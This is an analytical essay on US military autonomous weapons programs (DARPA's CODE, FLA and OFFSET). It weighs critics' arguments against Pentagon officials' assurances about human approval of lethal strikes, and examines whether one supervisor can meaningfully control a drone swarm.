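DARPA's promise of a human supervisor and Russell's description can both be accurate for the same flight, because a person can command a mission at takeoff and be out of contact an hour later. The important question is what the aircraft may do while nobody can reach them.

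Under the Pentagon's definition, a weapon can lose contact with its operator and make many decisions unsupervised without being autonomous, as long as a person chose its target. Scharre illustrates this with the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which DARPA also helped develop. In a video from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, a sailor launches two missiles at a particular enemy cruiser. The missiles lose communications and GPS on the way, steer around two unexpected threats, and detect five objects near the cruiser's expected position. They narrow the five to three, then settle on the one that matches the cruiser the sailor chose.

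Russell's argument therefore also requires that CODE's aircraft encounter a target that no person had selected before the radio failed, and that their rules let them attack it. DARPA's tests probably met both conditions in 2018, when the drones made simulated attacks on pop-up targets. Russell could not have known about those tests in May 2015, and DARPA's public documents at the time did not establish whether CODE would meet the conditions.

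### From what a drone can do to what the military intends

FLA had a much weaker connection to weapons. Its drones carried no weapons and did not search for targets. DARPA wanted small four-rotor drones to fly themselves through a cluttered warehouse at up to 45 miles per hour, though they flew far more slowly in its early videos. Research teams fitted commercial drones with cameras, sonar and laser sensors, and wrote software to detect and avoid obstacles. DARPA said the technology could let soldiers or rescue workers see inside a dangerous building before entering it.

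Scharre put Russell's criticism to Daniel Lee and Vijay Kumar, who led the FLA work at the University of Pennsylvania. Russell knew what Kumar's machines could do, having shown diplomats in Geneva a film of them in April 2015. Lee called their research "very basic" and said it would be useful across robotics, including industrial and consumer products. Kumar said that search and rescue had motivated the work. Scharre sided with the researchers. He argued that a fast drone with a bomb attached still needs a way to find its victims, and that FLA was no closer to autonomous weapons than self-driving cars are.

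When Scharre asked Russell about this, Russell conceded that FLA was not "cleanly directed only at autonomous weapon capability" and acknowledged that nothing showed DARPA was aiming for drones that hunt people. But he considered indoor flight a building block for such drones. He said it was "certainly one of the things you'd like to do" if you wanted to develop autonomous weapons.

That explanation supports a weaker claim than the one in *Nature*, because a technology can be useful for a weapon that nobody has planned. FLA would be good evidence of a plan only if DARPA were much less likely to have funded it without one, and DARPA had an obvious alternative reason to fund it. Suppose the agency would fund research on fast indoor flight 90 percent of the time if it were planning antipersonnel drones, and 80 percent of the time if it were not. Learning that it funded the research would then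 multiply the odds of a plan by 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1, which is too small a change to make an unlikely plan likely.

CODE passes this test more easily. DARPA evidently wanted aircraft that could attack without communications, since an agency interested only in reconnaissance would have had little reason to pay for attacks on pop-up targets in such scenarios. DARPA's best defense is that a research agency often funds a capability without deciding to use it. DARPA left approval to "pre-set mission rules", and a military service would have had to choose those rules. CODE is thus good evidence that the Pentagon wanted the ability to attack without communications, but not that any service planned to let drones select targets in war.

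### Russell's argument from the endpoint

Russell made another argument, which did not depend on DARPA's intentions, at the Geneva talks in April 2015, a month before the *Nature* comment. Mark Gubrud, a campaigner who covered the meeting for The New Atlantis (2015), reported that Russell criticized the whole discussion for concentrating on the next few years. Russell told governments they should instead ask "what is the end point of the arms race" and whether humanity would want to reach it. He expected physics, rather than AI, to limit such weapons.

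In his essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Russell suggests that the race ends with weapons far smaller and cheaper than a tank or an attack helicopter, because they need no human operator. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive, and a regular shipping container could hold a million of them. He calls the result "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction", though he says the scenario is speculative. He told Scharre that it would be "plenty" if 25 percent of the drones reached a target, which would be 250,000 people from one container.

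Human approval matters so much to this argument because it limits how "scalable" the weapons are. DARPA wanted one person to direct six or more CODE aircraft. At six drones each, a million drones would need about 167,000 supervisors, which few armies and no terrorist group could recruit. If the drones need no approval, one person can launch them all. That danger would remain even if the software identified people perfectly, so Russell came to regard the argument over whether machines can tell soldiers from civilians as a distraction on both sides.

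Neither of the programs Russell cited in *Nature* came close to a small antipersonnel weapon. DARPA intended CODE for existing military drones and missiles, which are large and expensive. FLA's quadcopters were nearer the right size but unarmed. The mismatch became clearer in late 2019, when supporters and opponents of a ban met at the physicist Max Tegmark's house in Boston and considered a compromise that would set a minimum weight and explosive payload for autonomous weapons. As Russell points out, this would have ruled out small antipersonnel drones but left the major powers free to develop autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. It would also have allowed CODE's larger aircraft. Russell would prefer a total ban, partly because accepting a size limit would mean conceding that machines may decide whom to kill.

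Article 36, a British group that helped popularize the phrase "meaningful human control", raised a similar fear in March 2019. In its summary of *Swarms*, a 2019 discussion paper, the group linked the prospect of "essentially unlimited numbers" of armed mini-drones to fears of scalable weapons of mass destruction. It listed the United States among several governments that had reportedly invested in swarms but named no DARPA program. Its example of new spending was the money the British government had just announced for "swarm squadrons". Article 36 also noted that swarms could do defensive and supporting jobs.

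The endpoint argument makes DARPA's programs less important as evidence. Russell writes that all the component technologies existed by 2015. Hobby shops sold quadcopters, self-driving cars could track pedestrians, and robots could map a building or a neighborhood. His colleagues in robotics thought a team could build an autonomous weapon in "18 months, tops". If they were right, canceling FLA would have delayed such weapons very little. The argument supports restricting the weapons by treaty much more than it supports suspicion of a particular research project. Russell does not oppose military research in general. He has accepted Pentagon money for basic research, although he told Scharre that he would "certainly think twice" about joining a project like FLA.

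A critic who argues that a weapon is possible also has to explain why earlier weapons would lead to it. A government could develop armed drones that attack missile launchers and never build tiny ones that kill people by the thousand.

### PAX and the slippery slope

In April 2019, Slijper and colleagues placed weapons on a continuum from simple automation to full autonomy and described "a slippery slope where the human role is gradually diminishing". They argued that governments should draw a clear line by guaranteeing meaningful human control over every decision to use force. Their list of American military programs begins with CODE.

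OFFSET has a smaller part in PAX's report. PAX mentions the program's goal of swarms of 250 or more robots, but uses it mainly to illustrate DARPA's ties to universities and technology companies. The report lists Carnegie Mellon, Cornell and a startup called Corenova Technologies among OFFSET's partners. This suited PAX's aim of persuading researchers and companies not to contribute to autonomous weapons. PAX does not argue that OFFSET's robots would choose whom to attack.

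Their account of CODE quotes DARPA's sentence about aircraft finding and engaging targets but leaves out the one just before it, in which DARPA described a supervisor who would approve or disapprove the team's actions. They did mention a human role when they discussed ATLAS, an Army project to help ground vehicles find and engage targets at least three times faster than crews could by hand, adding that a person apparently makes the final decision to attack. Someone who knew CODE only from their report could reasonably think that no person approved the aircraft's actions.

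Slijper and colleagues cautioned that, because much of the technical information is secret, PAX "does not draw conclusions from these perceived levels of autonomy and human control". This is sensible, but it undercuts the slope argument. Nobody can claim that the human role is shrinking without some idea of how large it was before and how large it is now.

CODE, ATLAS and a project for an armed unmanned warship were all under way at about the same time, and they served different purposes. The critics' examples can therefore show that the military wanted autonomy in many places, but not that people were losing control over a decision they used to make.

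DARPA's CODE program aimed to let one person direct six drones. DARPA complained that a typical drone needed a pilot and a sensor operator, so six drones required 12 people at the controls, not counting the analysts. CODE would therefore sharply reduce human attention, which partly supports PAX's argument. But most of those 12 people were flying aircraft and pointing cameras, and a single commander could replace them all while still approving every strike.

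The Army's 2017 robotics strategy is stronger evidence of a drift toward autonomous weapons because it lists the steps the Army intended to take. Michael Klare, a professor emeritus of peace and world security studies, quotes the strategy in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* (2019), an article for the Arms Control Association. The Army expected to start with tethered robots and move on to wireless remote control, then to robots with "semi-autonomous functions", and finally to "fully autonomous systems". However, the strategy covers robots of every kind, including supply vehicles, which may be fully autonomous without selecting anything to attack.

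#### What could stop the slide

The best reply to PAX is that a service cannot move unnoticed from drones that wait for approval to drones that attack unless a supervisor objects. Directive 3000.09 requires a senior review of that change, barring an exemption or waiver. Commanders also have reasons to resist the change. Slijper and colleagues themselves cite an August 2018 Pentagon strategy document reporting that commanders were reluctant to surrender control to such systems, partly because they lacked confidence in machine learning.

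Older weapons also suggest that one step need not lead quickly to the next. The Phalanx gun, which many navies use to protect ships, can fire at incoming missiles without an operator's approval, but Klare notes that it cannot search for targets and that operators are always present. Israel's Harpy drone can circle for hours and attack enemy radars that it finds by itself. Israel developed it around 1990, yet nearly three decades later Klare still counted it among the few weapons with this ability.

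PAX has a good answer to this, although its report does not spell it out. Human control can weaken a great deal before a weapon reaches the barrier. Imagine that each drone in a team finds one possible target a minute, and that a supervisor must approve or reject every one:

- With one drone, the supervisor has 60 seconds for each decision.
- With six drones, the number DARPA gave for CODE, the supervisor has 10 seconds.
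- With 30 drones, the largest combined number of real and simulated aircraft in the 2018 tests, the supervisor has 2 seconds.

All three teams are semi-autonomous under the directive, so none needs the senior review. In the third, however, decisions would come so fast that the supervisor could do little except click "Yes". The directive's general requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" might rule this out, but it sets no minimum time for a decision. Nobody has shown that DARPA's commanders had to decide that quickly, and a military service could avoid the problem by adding supervisors or making the drones wait. The slippery-slope argument is therefore much more convincing as a warning that human approval may become a formality than as a prediction that the Pentagon will gradually abolish it.

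### Competition between states

Klare's main argument is that the United States, Russia and China all fear falling behind in autonomy, so they may field robotic weapons before anyone understands how those weapons fail. To keep up with the others, each may also give its machines more freedom, with "ever-diminishing oversight" as the result. He quotes a 2018 warning from the Congressional Research Service. Despite the Pentagon's insistence on a "man in the loop", the Service thought it "possible if not likely" that the US military could feel compelled to develop fully autonomous weapons, because enemy weapons might leave it no time to consult a person.

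Klare's leading case is Sea Hunter, a 132-foot crewless ship that DARPA and the Navy launched in 2016. It was meant to spend months at sea searching for enemy submarines and reporting what it found to people elsewhere. People would still decide whether to attack, but Klare expects that later ships of this type might attack submarines on their own. He does not mention CODE, OFFSET or Gremlins.

One of the dangers he describes would not require autonomous weapons. Russia and China rely partly on submarines and mobile launchers to be able to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If swarms of drones could find them, either country might feel pressure to fire its missiles early in a crisis. The pressure would be much the same even if an American officer had to approve every shot, because it comes from the drones' ability to find the launchers and submarines.

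CODE would have served Klare's argument better than Sea Hunter. In its notice to industry, DARPA said it expected future wars to involve stronger threats, moving targets and a "contested electromagnetic spectrum", meaning that enemies would interfere with radio and radar. Jamming gives commanders a reason to let the drones attack without asking, even if the enemy has no autonomous weapons, because a mobile launcher may escape before approval arrives. Klare and the Congressional Research Service mostly imagine the United States responding to its rivals' autonomous weapons, whereas DARPA designed CODE largely in response to their jamming and air defenses.

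Besides competing with Russia and China, DARPA wanted to save money on crews and get more use out of old aircraft. It would have had those reasons even without that competition.

#### Whether rivalry requires delegation

The pressure a rival creates depends on the time available. Sending a commander one picture over CODE's minimum link could take 3.2 seconds. An antiship missile flying at 300 meters per second covers almost a kilometer in that time, so a ship's crew may well be unable to approve each defensive shot. A missile launcher on land usually needs minutes to pack up and leave. The Congressional Research Service's warning therefore applies best to defense against fast weapons, for which the Pentagon already allowed autonomy under human supervision. It applies less well to the strikes DARPA had in mind for CODE, except when the radio fails completely.

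Competition also gives governments reasons to keep people involved. A weapon that attacks the wrong ship may kill the owner's own sailors or widen a war the owner wanted to contain. Scharre, speaking in Geneva alongside Russell, said that a person could act as a moral agent and also as a "human fuse" if a weapon went wrong. He also worried about escalation, because rival states would keep their software secret and could not predict how their machines would react to one another. Gubrud reports that Scharre proposed international "rules of the road" and "firebreaks" for armed autonomous systems.

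Gubrud shared the fear but disliked the remedy. He compared the danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped push the Dow Jones index down almost a tenth within minutes. The market recovered most of its losses, but he doubted that nuclear powers would recover the same way from a "flash war." On behalf of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who favor a ban, he asked whether talks on such rules would end up legalizing killer robots. Both men accepted that rivalry creates pressure, but they disagreed about whether states could manage the weapons or would have to forgo them. CODE's documents could not have settled that disagreement.

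Klare's later article, *The Killer Robots Are Here. It's Time to Be Worried* (2024), turned to DARPA's Mosaic projects, which aimed to link many cheap machines, crewed and uncrewed, so that commanders could combine them in different ways. Klare fears that a swarm of such machines might invent tactics that nobody programmed, which computer scientists call emergent behavior. He imagines a swarm ordered to destroy every radar and antiaircraft missile battery in a given area. This order closely resembles the one the operator gave Disco Group in DARPA's CODE video.

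Inventing a tactic is different from choosing a target, though. A swarm could find a surprising way to approach a missile battery and still wait for permission to fire, while a single drone with simple, predictable software could select and attack a target by itself. CODE also left less room for improvisation than Klare's imagined swarm, because it used "plays" that people had prepared in advance.

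Klare assumes that designers would program a swarm to return to base if it lost contact, and he wonders whether the machines might override that instruction. But DARPA wanted the aircraft in its CODE program to continue the mission after losing contact, so they could carry out an attack their commander no longer wanted without overriding any instruction. If the two sides agreed to a ceasefire while the radio was jammed, the commander could not call the aircraft back.

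## Who did Pentagon officials say would decide to use force?

Pentagon officials said publicly that people would decide to use force, but they did not all mean the same decision. Some promised that a person would approve each attack. Others meant that a commander would launch the mission or release a weapon into an area, and the machines could then choose among the targets they found. CODE's software could support either arrangement, so a general promise of human control did not establish which one a military service would use.

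### What DARPA left to commanders

In an interview for *Army of None*, Scharre asked Bradford Tousley, whose DARPA office ran CODE, what people would do once machines could reliably destroy targets on their own. "That final decision is with humans, period," Tousley said. But when Scharre asked whether a person would have to authorize every target, Tousley called that "a rule of engagement-dependent decision." In an intense war against an equal opponent, he said, the rules might be looser, and forces would rely on the autonomy engineers had built in. He still wanted a slow data link to keep a person involved, and he did not expect jamming everywhere all the time.

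Tousley evidently used "final decision" to mean command of the mission. He predicted that there would always be people "in the loop, on the loop—whatever you want to call it", at least until computers could match them at abstract decisions. He treated the difference between "in the loop" and "on the loop" as a matter of wording, but it determines whether a drone that gets no answer from its operator holds its fire or attacks.

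Tousley wanted people in command because they are better than machines at spotting anomalies and reacting to surprises. That is also a reason to have them approve individual targets. If a bus full of civilians stops beside a missile launcher, a commander who approved only the mission may never find out.

Tousley said DARPA's staff debated how far they were willing to go, but he thought others should decide whether to use autonomous weapons, which he described as a question of policy and military employment. He said DARPA's job was to "take that technical question off the table" by showing that a capability could exist, which would give commanders the option. Scharre concluded that Tousley was not being evasive or hiding a secret program, but saw CODE as the next step in decades of automation and was not mainly concerned with how much freedom the machines had to choose targets.

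### What Work and Selva promised

Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, was the Pentagon's second-highest civilian official and its leading advocate of robotics. He gave his best-known assurance at a Washington Post event on March 30, 2016. "We will not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a decision," he said, according to the newspaper's report, which the Daily Herald carried as *The killer robot threat*. He then made an exception for events too fast for humans to react to, "like cyber or electronic warfare".

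Those examples mostly involve hacking and jamming, but the same reasoning could apply to missiles. Work also left room for a change of policy. According to *No plans for killer US military robots... yet* (2016), he said the United States might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete. By October, he sounded firmer. In a New York Times interview excerpted in *The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'* (Perlongo, 2016), he said of life-and-death decisions that "there will always be a man in the loop".

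As an example of what he counted as being in the loop, Work described to Scharre firing a missile from 150 nautical miles away into an area where sensors had located a Russian battalion. The missile would choose among the battalion's tanks, artillery and other vehicles. He was also comfortable with weapons that circle over an area and pick their own targets, if officers had first estimated the risk to civilians and friendly forces. If they were fairly sure no friendly forces were there, he said, "Let the weapon decide." He thought a person still made the targeting decision by launching the weapon and specifying which types of target it could attack.

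Under Directive 3000.09, the missile fired at the battalion might be semi-autonomous, because a person had selected a specific group of targets. The circling weapon would be autonomous if its operator had chosen only an area and a type of target. Work's "man in the loop" therefore covered some weapons that his own department classed as autonomous. A CODE-equipped missile sent to destroy any launcher in a valley would seem to meet his standard, even if no one approved the specific target. Work was less sure about uncrewed combat aircraft that make their own targeting decisions. Those aircraft more closely resemble CODE's drones. He drew the line at general artificial intelligence that could rewrite its own code.

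General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's second-highest-ranking officer, made a more specific commitment two months before Work's. In a talk on January 21, 2016, he said he would let a weapon learn a target's "signature", such as its sound or shape, and then identify the target, according to a transcript published by Brookings (2016), a Washington think tank. A human would then have "the responsibility to make the decision to prosecute the target", meaning to attack it. A human would therefore approve each target, though Selva said this was as far as he would go "at this point".

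Selva's commitment concerned weapons that learn. The moderator, Michael O'Hanlon, had asked about munitions that wait above a likely route for enemy tanks and attack when they detect a known signature. Selva called them "robotic, but not intelligent" because engineers had written and tested every rule they followed. His commitment may therefore not have covered CODE aircraft that recognized launchers by fixed, hand-written rules, although the directive would class them as autonomous if they attacked without approval.

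Selva's next widely quoted statement was broader. *US Won't Use 'Terminator' That Makes Lethal Decisions* (2016) reported on August 25 that he had described a "fairly bright line" against tools that "absolve humans of the decision to inflict violence on the enemy". A fuller account, Garamone (2017), shows that he defined this line in more than one way. Selva opposed weapons "wholly and utterly autonomous of human interaction" and systems that relieve leaders of the decision "to execute a military operation". Neither objection applies to CODE, because a commander starts every mission. But Garamone also reports that Selva found it unacceptable for an onboard computer to decide on deadly force within programmed limits. That would rule out an attack by CODE's drones on a pop-up target that nobody had approved.

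According to the transcript of a July 2017 Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, Senator Gary Peters told Selva that the Pentagon would not allow a machine to take lethal action without a human operator "in the decision-making loop", and asked about renewing the directive. Selva predicted "a raucous debate in the Department" and said he favored "keeping that restriction", although no such restriction existed. He did not think it reasonable "to put robots in charge of whether or not we take a human life".

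The Navy had already accepted an exception to that principle. Sailors can set the Aegis system, which defends warships, to fire interceptors by itself, and it could shoot down an aircraft with people aboard. Scharre (2017) pointed out that week, in *Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs Comments on Autonomous Weapons*, that more than thirty countries had defensive weapons with similar automatic modes. Selva was probably thinking of robots used to attack. He would not publicly discuss details of the military's work on autonomy, particularly for "the projection of force into denied areas", which was the purpose of CODE.

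### The Pentagon's own correction

In March 2019, Pentagon spokesperson Elissa Smith pointed out that the directive never mentions a "human in the loop." She was replying to a reporter who had used the phrase in a question. Breaking Defense published her statement in *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019), during the controversy over ATLAS, the Army's targeting project. The Army was insisting that, in keeping with Pentagon policy, a person would always make the final decision to fire.

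Smith's correction concerned what the directive requires, so it did not contradict what Work or Selva said the Pentagon intended to do. An official can sincerely promise that people will approve attacks even if the directive does not require it, but the promise lasts only as long as the department's leaders want to keep it. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complained that Pentagon officials still cited the nonexistent requirement after Smith's correction, and one cited it again in a 2026 statement to NOTUS.

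Breaking Defense argued instead that the United States had no such weapons because its military did not want them. For at least eight years, officers and officials had told the reporter that they wanted AI to help people, not replace them, and that well-trained troops were one of the country's main advantages. If so, the military's attitudes protected human control better than the directive did, though those attitudes can change without any public announcement.

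### The case for autonomy

According to Slijper and colleagues, the US delegation told the Geneva talks on April 13, 2018 that autonomy could help armed forces obey the law of war, including the principles of distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires armed forces to attack only military targets. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The delegation wanted to use the technology to protect both friendly forces and civilians.

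Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer under President Obama, gave Scharre an example in which those aims conflict. In Israel, he had sat in a tank whose Trophy defense system automatically intercepted a rocket-propelled grenade. Engineers could also program such a tank to shoot back at whoever had fired. That might prevent a second shot and save the crew, but it could kill anyone else in the line of fire. Kendall thought the Pentagon also had to consider the danger to its own troops if it refused to use the technology.

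The fullest statement of the government's case is *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* (Ford 2020), a State Department paper of April 20, 2020. Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, argued that meaningful human control is harder to define than it sounds. A fighter pilot decides whether to fire, but software has already combined and ranked the data from radar and other sensors. If the display warns that an enemy jet has locked on and is about to shoot, almost any pilot will fire first. Much of the human judgment came earlier, from the people who designed the sensors and programmed the software. Ford concluded that judgment during a weapon's "development and deployment" may often matter more for compliance with the law than control at the moment of attack.

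The example shows that a person's approval can be little more than a reflex. Campaigners share that worry. They would give the person more time and information, whereas Ford would sometimes let earlier decisions replace approval.

Ford's argument is most convincing where there are few civilians. He suggested that lethal autonomy might be appropriate in a large desert tank battle, in air combat over a front line or in combat between underwater vehicles. DARPA's own interface video includes a hospital, which suggests that CODE's designers could not count on such settings.

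Ford also argued that existing law is enough. People and states remain responsible for how they use a weapon, however autonomous it is, and US reviewers check before deployment whether forces can use it lawfully. They consider where it will operate, the tactics for using it and the expected rules of engagement. Tousley's comments show a weakness in this safeguard. If commanders relax those rules in a desperate war, the reviewers' judgment will rest on conditions that no longer hold.

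Ford considers a ban difficult to define and nearly impossible to verify. Inspectors would need the source code of each country's most advanced weapons, and a government could change the software as soon as they left. It could also have a second computer send the "human" approval. Russia and China might therefore violate a ban that democracies would obey. Verifying CODE would be especially hard because approval could depend on software settings. American assurances were equally hard to verify, since foreign governments could not inspect CODE's software and had to take Work and Selva at their word.

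### Whether commanders would trust the weapons

Officials often added that commanders would not use a weapon they did not trust. Tousley told Scharre that unless a commander trusted an autonomous system to carry out the mission as expected, "they'll never deploy it in the first place". Kendall's early career in Army air defense offers some historical support. His unit never used the Hawk missile system's automatic mode, though he could imagine an emergency in which it would.

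Tousley's greatest worry was testing, on which trust depends. He acknowledged that a swarm able to carry out a mission might do so against the wrong target. Engineers could run millions of computer simulations but would struggle to cover every situation the machines might meet. He feared that the technology for autonomy would "far surpass our ability to test it".

DARPA's February 2019 demonstration of CODE consisted of four runs. A system that failed 53 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing four runs without a failure (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 runs, testers would need about 3,000 consecutive runs without a failure. DARPA did not design its four runs to measure reliability, and simulations can supply thousands more. However, simulation results apply to combat only if the simulations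 resemble it, and an enemy will try to create situations the testers did not foresee.

Software that learns is even harder to test. Selva, who was still flying, told the Brookings audience that an examiner assesses a pilot by asking questions about the aircraft and then trying to make the pilot break the rules. Nobody had yet built software that could explain what it had learned, as a pilot can. Without such an explanation, he said, the military could not be highly confident that the technology would do what people wanted.

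The argument from trust gives good reason to think commanders would reject an unreliable weapon. It is less reassuring to people who object to machines choosing whom to kill, because better testing would remove the commanders' reason for refusing. People may also trust a weapon too readily. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the Pentagon's National Defense University, warns that as tools become more capable, people tend to doubt them less and rely on them more.

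### How each level relied on the others

DARPA was developing the technology so that others could decide how to use it. Tousley left approval to policymakers and commanders, but the policymakers had not yet decided. Under the directive, Kendall was one of three officials who would have had to approve an autonomous weapon. He asked Scharre whether a person should control the act of firing or only accept the rules by which software identifies an enemy. "I don't think we've decided that yet," Kendall said, adding that the Pentagon would face the question once the technology was ready.

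Commanders could choose only among the options engineers had given them. Without CODE's interface, for example, a policy of human approval would have had little effect when the radio was weak. Engineers also influence decisions that look technical, such as how closely a truck must resemble a launcher before the software labels it as one. If Ford was right that human judgment during development can replace approval at the moment of attack, developers have to make some of the judgments that Tousley wanted to leave to others.

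An assurance is most reliable when it concerns something the speaker controls. Tousley could say with authority what DARPA was building and why, but not how an Air Force commander would use it ten years later. Work and Selva could speak for the Pentagon's leadership in 2016 and 2017, but they could not bind their successors after Work left office in 2017 and Selva retired in 2019. A commander can promise to approve every target in a particular operation, but no commander was using CODE in combat.

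Secrecy further weakened the leaders' assurances. At the same event where he promised not to delegate lethal authority, Work said the Pentagon would "reveal for deterrence" and "conceal for war-fighting advantage", the Daily Herald reported. Russell told Breaking Defense that a declared intention and a real one "are not the same thing". He thought pursuing partial autonomy would cause less alarm if the United States were also seeking a ban on full autonomy. Work's statement could still be true. In 2019 the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organization, found that none of the current and former officials it interviewed about AI weapons knew of anyone in the military trying to remove people entirely from lethal decisions.

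Smith told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, a claim that is easier to check. It fits Kendall's earlier remark that the Pentagon had nothing "even remotely close to autonomously lethal", and CODE's tests do not contradict it, because they did not need the review. By September 2023, the Pentagon would no longer give such information. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson told DefenseScoop the department could not comment on the review process for any particular system.

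Several officials also expected their position to change if an enemy gained an advantage. According to slides by Scharre (2018), Kendall said in August 2016 that other countries would be less constrained and that the United States would have "a fundamental disadvantage" if it held back. After leaving office, Work asked the Center for Public Integrity at what point in a war at machine speed "is the human an impediment?"

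Larry Schuette, director of research at the Office of Naval Research, saw little military need for autonomous weapons, but he told Scharre that Americans would oppose robots that hunt and kill "until we decide we can't live without them". His example was unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines sink merchant ships without warning. The US Navy spent the 1920s and 1930s saying it would never fight that way, then ordered its submarines to do so four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

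The Navy could change its policy that quickly because it already had the submarines. An armed service without autonomous weapons would normally need years to develop and test them. But the Center for Public Integrity reported that many weapons then in development would need only minor changes to attack without human approval. If a service had already equipped its drones with CODE and prepared team tactics for attacking without approval, it too could change the rule in hours.

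## Can one person supervise a swarm like OFFSET's?

In 2021, DARPA's OFFSET program demonstrated that one trained person can direct about 100 small robots on a mission lasting hours. Nobody has shown that the same person could also judge 100 possible targets. OFFSET's robots identified enemies by reading coded tags, so the program produced very little evidence about deciding whom to attack.

### The exercise near Seattle

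Knight (2021) described in Wired an OFFSET exercise held in August 2020, about 40 miles south of Seattle. Several dozen drones and small ground robots searched for terrorists among a group of buildings. No operator could watch that many machines closely, so the robots had instructions to find enemy fighters and "eliminate" them when necessary.

The robots received an overall objective, and their software worked out a plan. Some surrounded buildings while others searched the area. Simulated explosives put a few out of action. Some robots detected radio beacons that stood in for enemy fighters and chose to attack them. The robots carried no weapons, so an attack was only an exchange of radio signals.

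OFFSET's Seattle-area experiment took place at Joint Base Lewis-McChord, which has a mock town for urban training. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper by Northrop Grumman's OFFSET team, dates it to June 2020. Knight mentions several drills that summer, which may explain the difference in dates.

In Knight's account, people set the mission and the robots picked individual targets. An armed swarm that worked this way would be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, even if a supervisor could stop an attack. The exercise is therefore stronger evidence for the critics than anything PAX cited from OFFSET in 2019.

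Timothy Chung, OFFSET's program manager, told Knight that the exercises explored when a human operator should and should not make decisions for the robots. People may react too slowly if a swarm comes under attack from several directions. "Actually, the systems can do better from not having someone intervene," Chung said.

Whether Chung was right depends on what "better" means. A swarm that responds at once may lose fewer robots and finish more missions, but it may also attack people whom a slower human would have spared. The exercise used beacons in place of people, so it could test the swarm's speed and coordination but not how well it could tell enemies from other people. Chung acknowledged that the project assumed AI would eventually identify enemies reliably enough for the military to trust it.

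### Reading a tag and recognizing a person

DARPA marked the objects in OFFSET's mock battles with AprilTags, which are printed patterns similar to QR codes. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) describe how the tags worked for the team led by Raytheon BBN, the program's other main contractor. A robot's camera read a tag, and software looked up the tag's number in a table. The number might stand for a building, a civilian, an enemy fighter or a bomb.

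Some tags had a Bluetooth transmitter that could send a signal to disable a robot that went too close to an enemy or a bomb. A robot with the right simulated equipment could disable the enemy first.

For the final experiment, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, the organizers put out 1,901 different tags. According to Northrop Grumman's paper, they printed one tag inside another. From a distance, a robot could read only the outer tag, which might identify the object as a person. It had to come closer to read the inner tag and learn whether that person was hostile. This imitated one real difficulty, since a drone often has to approach people to see what they are doing.

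The tags left out almost everything else. A man with a rifle may be an enemy fighter, a police officer or someone guarding his home. A fighter who is surrendering, or too badly wounded to fight, is no longer a lawful target but still wears the same uniform. Knight gives the example of software that learns to recognize a certain uniform and mistakenly targets someone in similar clothes. Software that reads "hostile" from a table avoids these problems because the person who wrote the table has already solved them.

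Adams and colleagues say DARPA used tags so the teams could concentrate on making the swarms larger. That was sensible for research on coordinating robots. In DARPA's announcement of the final results, Chung said the swarm capabilities were "rapidly nearing availability for future operations". This may have been true of launching, searching and dividing up tasks, but OFFSET gave no comparable reason to think that its robots could recognize a lawful human target.

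### A hundred separate decisions

General John Murray, who led the Army's modernization command, spoke at the US Military Academy in April 2021. According to Knight, he asked whether a person could choose which targets to attack if that meant deciding on 100 of them one at a time, and whether a human in the loop was even necessary.

If each decision takes ten seconds, one supervisor needs 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, to make 100 decisions. That is far too long if 100 enemy drones are about to strike. Ten supervisors dividing the decisions equally could finish in 100 seconds, which may still be too long. But 17 minutes might be acceptable for targets that stay in place and pose no immediate danger.

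Targets may also appear gradually. In one run at Fort Campbell, 100 of Northrop Grumman's robots detected 600 tagged objects in about 20 minutes, or one every two seconds. A supervisor who spent ten seconds on each would need 100 minutes to review them all. But many of the tags marked things such as building labels, which require no decision about force. If one in ten had marked a possible target, a new target would have appeared every 20 seconds on average, and decisions would have taken half of the supervisor's time.

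Scharre told Wired that the debate should go beyond whether a human is in the loop. If a person decides to attack a swarm of enemy drones, he asked, "does the human need to individually select each target?" The alternatives are to approve targets in groups or approve the whole mission. The times below assume that a person takes 10 seconds to approve a single target and 30 seconds to approve a group.

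| What the person approves | Decisions for 100 targets | Time needed | What the person can judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each target | 100 | About 17 minutes | Who or what each target is, and what is near it |
| Ten groups of ten | 10 | 5 minutes | Whether the group is hostile, and what is near it |
| The whole mission | 1 | None during the mission | Whether the objective and the expected risk to civilians justify sending the swarm |

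Approving a group works well in Scharre's example because the targets are all drones from the same enemy, with no civilians among them. People in a town are harder to group. Suppose software labels people as enemy fighters, and each label has a 2 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that a group of ten includes at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. A supervisor with 30 seconds for the group has three seconds to look at each person, compared with ten seconds when approving people one at a time.

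The choice also affects how the Pentagon classifies the weapon. A swarm can remain semi-autonomous if its supervisor approves the specific groups it attacks, but one sent to attack any enemy fighters in the town would be autonomous.

Lieutenant General Clinton Hinote, a senior Air Force officer in charge of strategy, said at a conference that the debate over removing people from the loop of lethal autonomous systems "has not been settled yet". At the same event, Michael Kanaan, who directed operations for an Air Force AI program at MIT, said that AI should do more of the work of finding and distinguishing targets while people made high-level decisions, and that he thought "that's where we're going".

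These remarks are consistent with Directive 3000.09, but they fit poorly with General Selva's assurance five years earlier that a human would decide whether to attack each target a learning weapon identified. Hinote was describing a debate and Kanaan was expressing a personal view, so neither announced a change of policy. But a foreign government that had relied on Selva's assurance would have had reason to doubt how long it would last.

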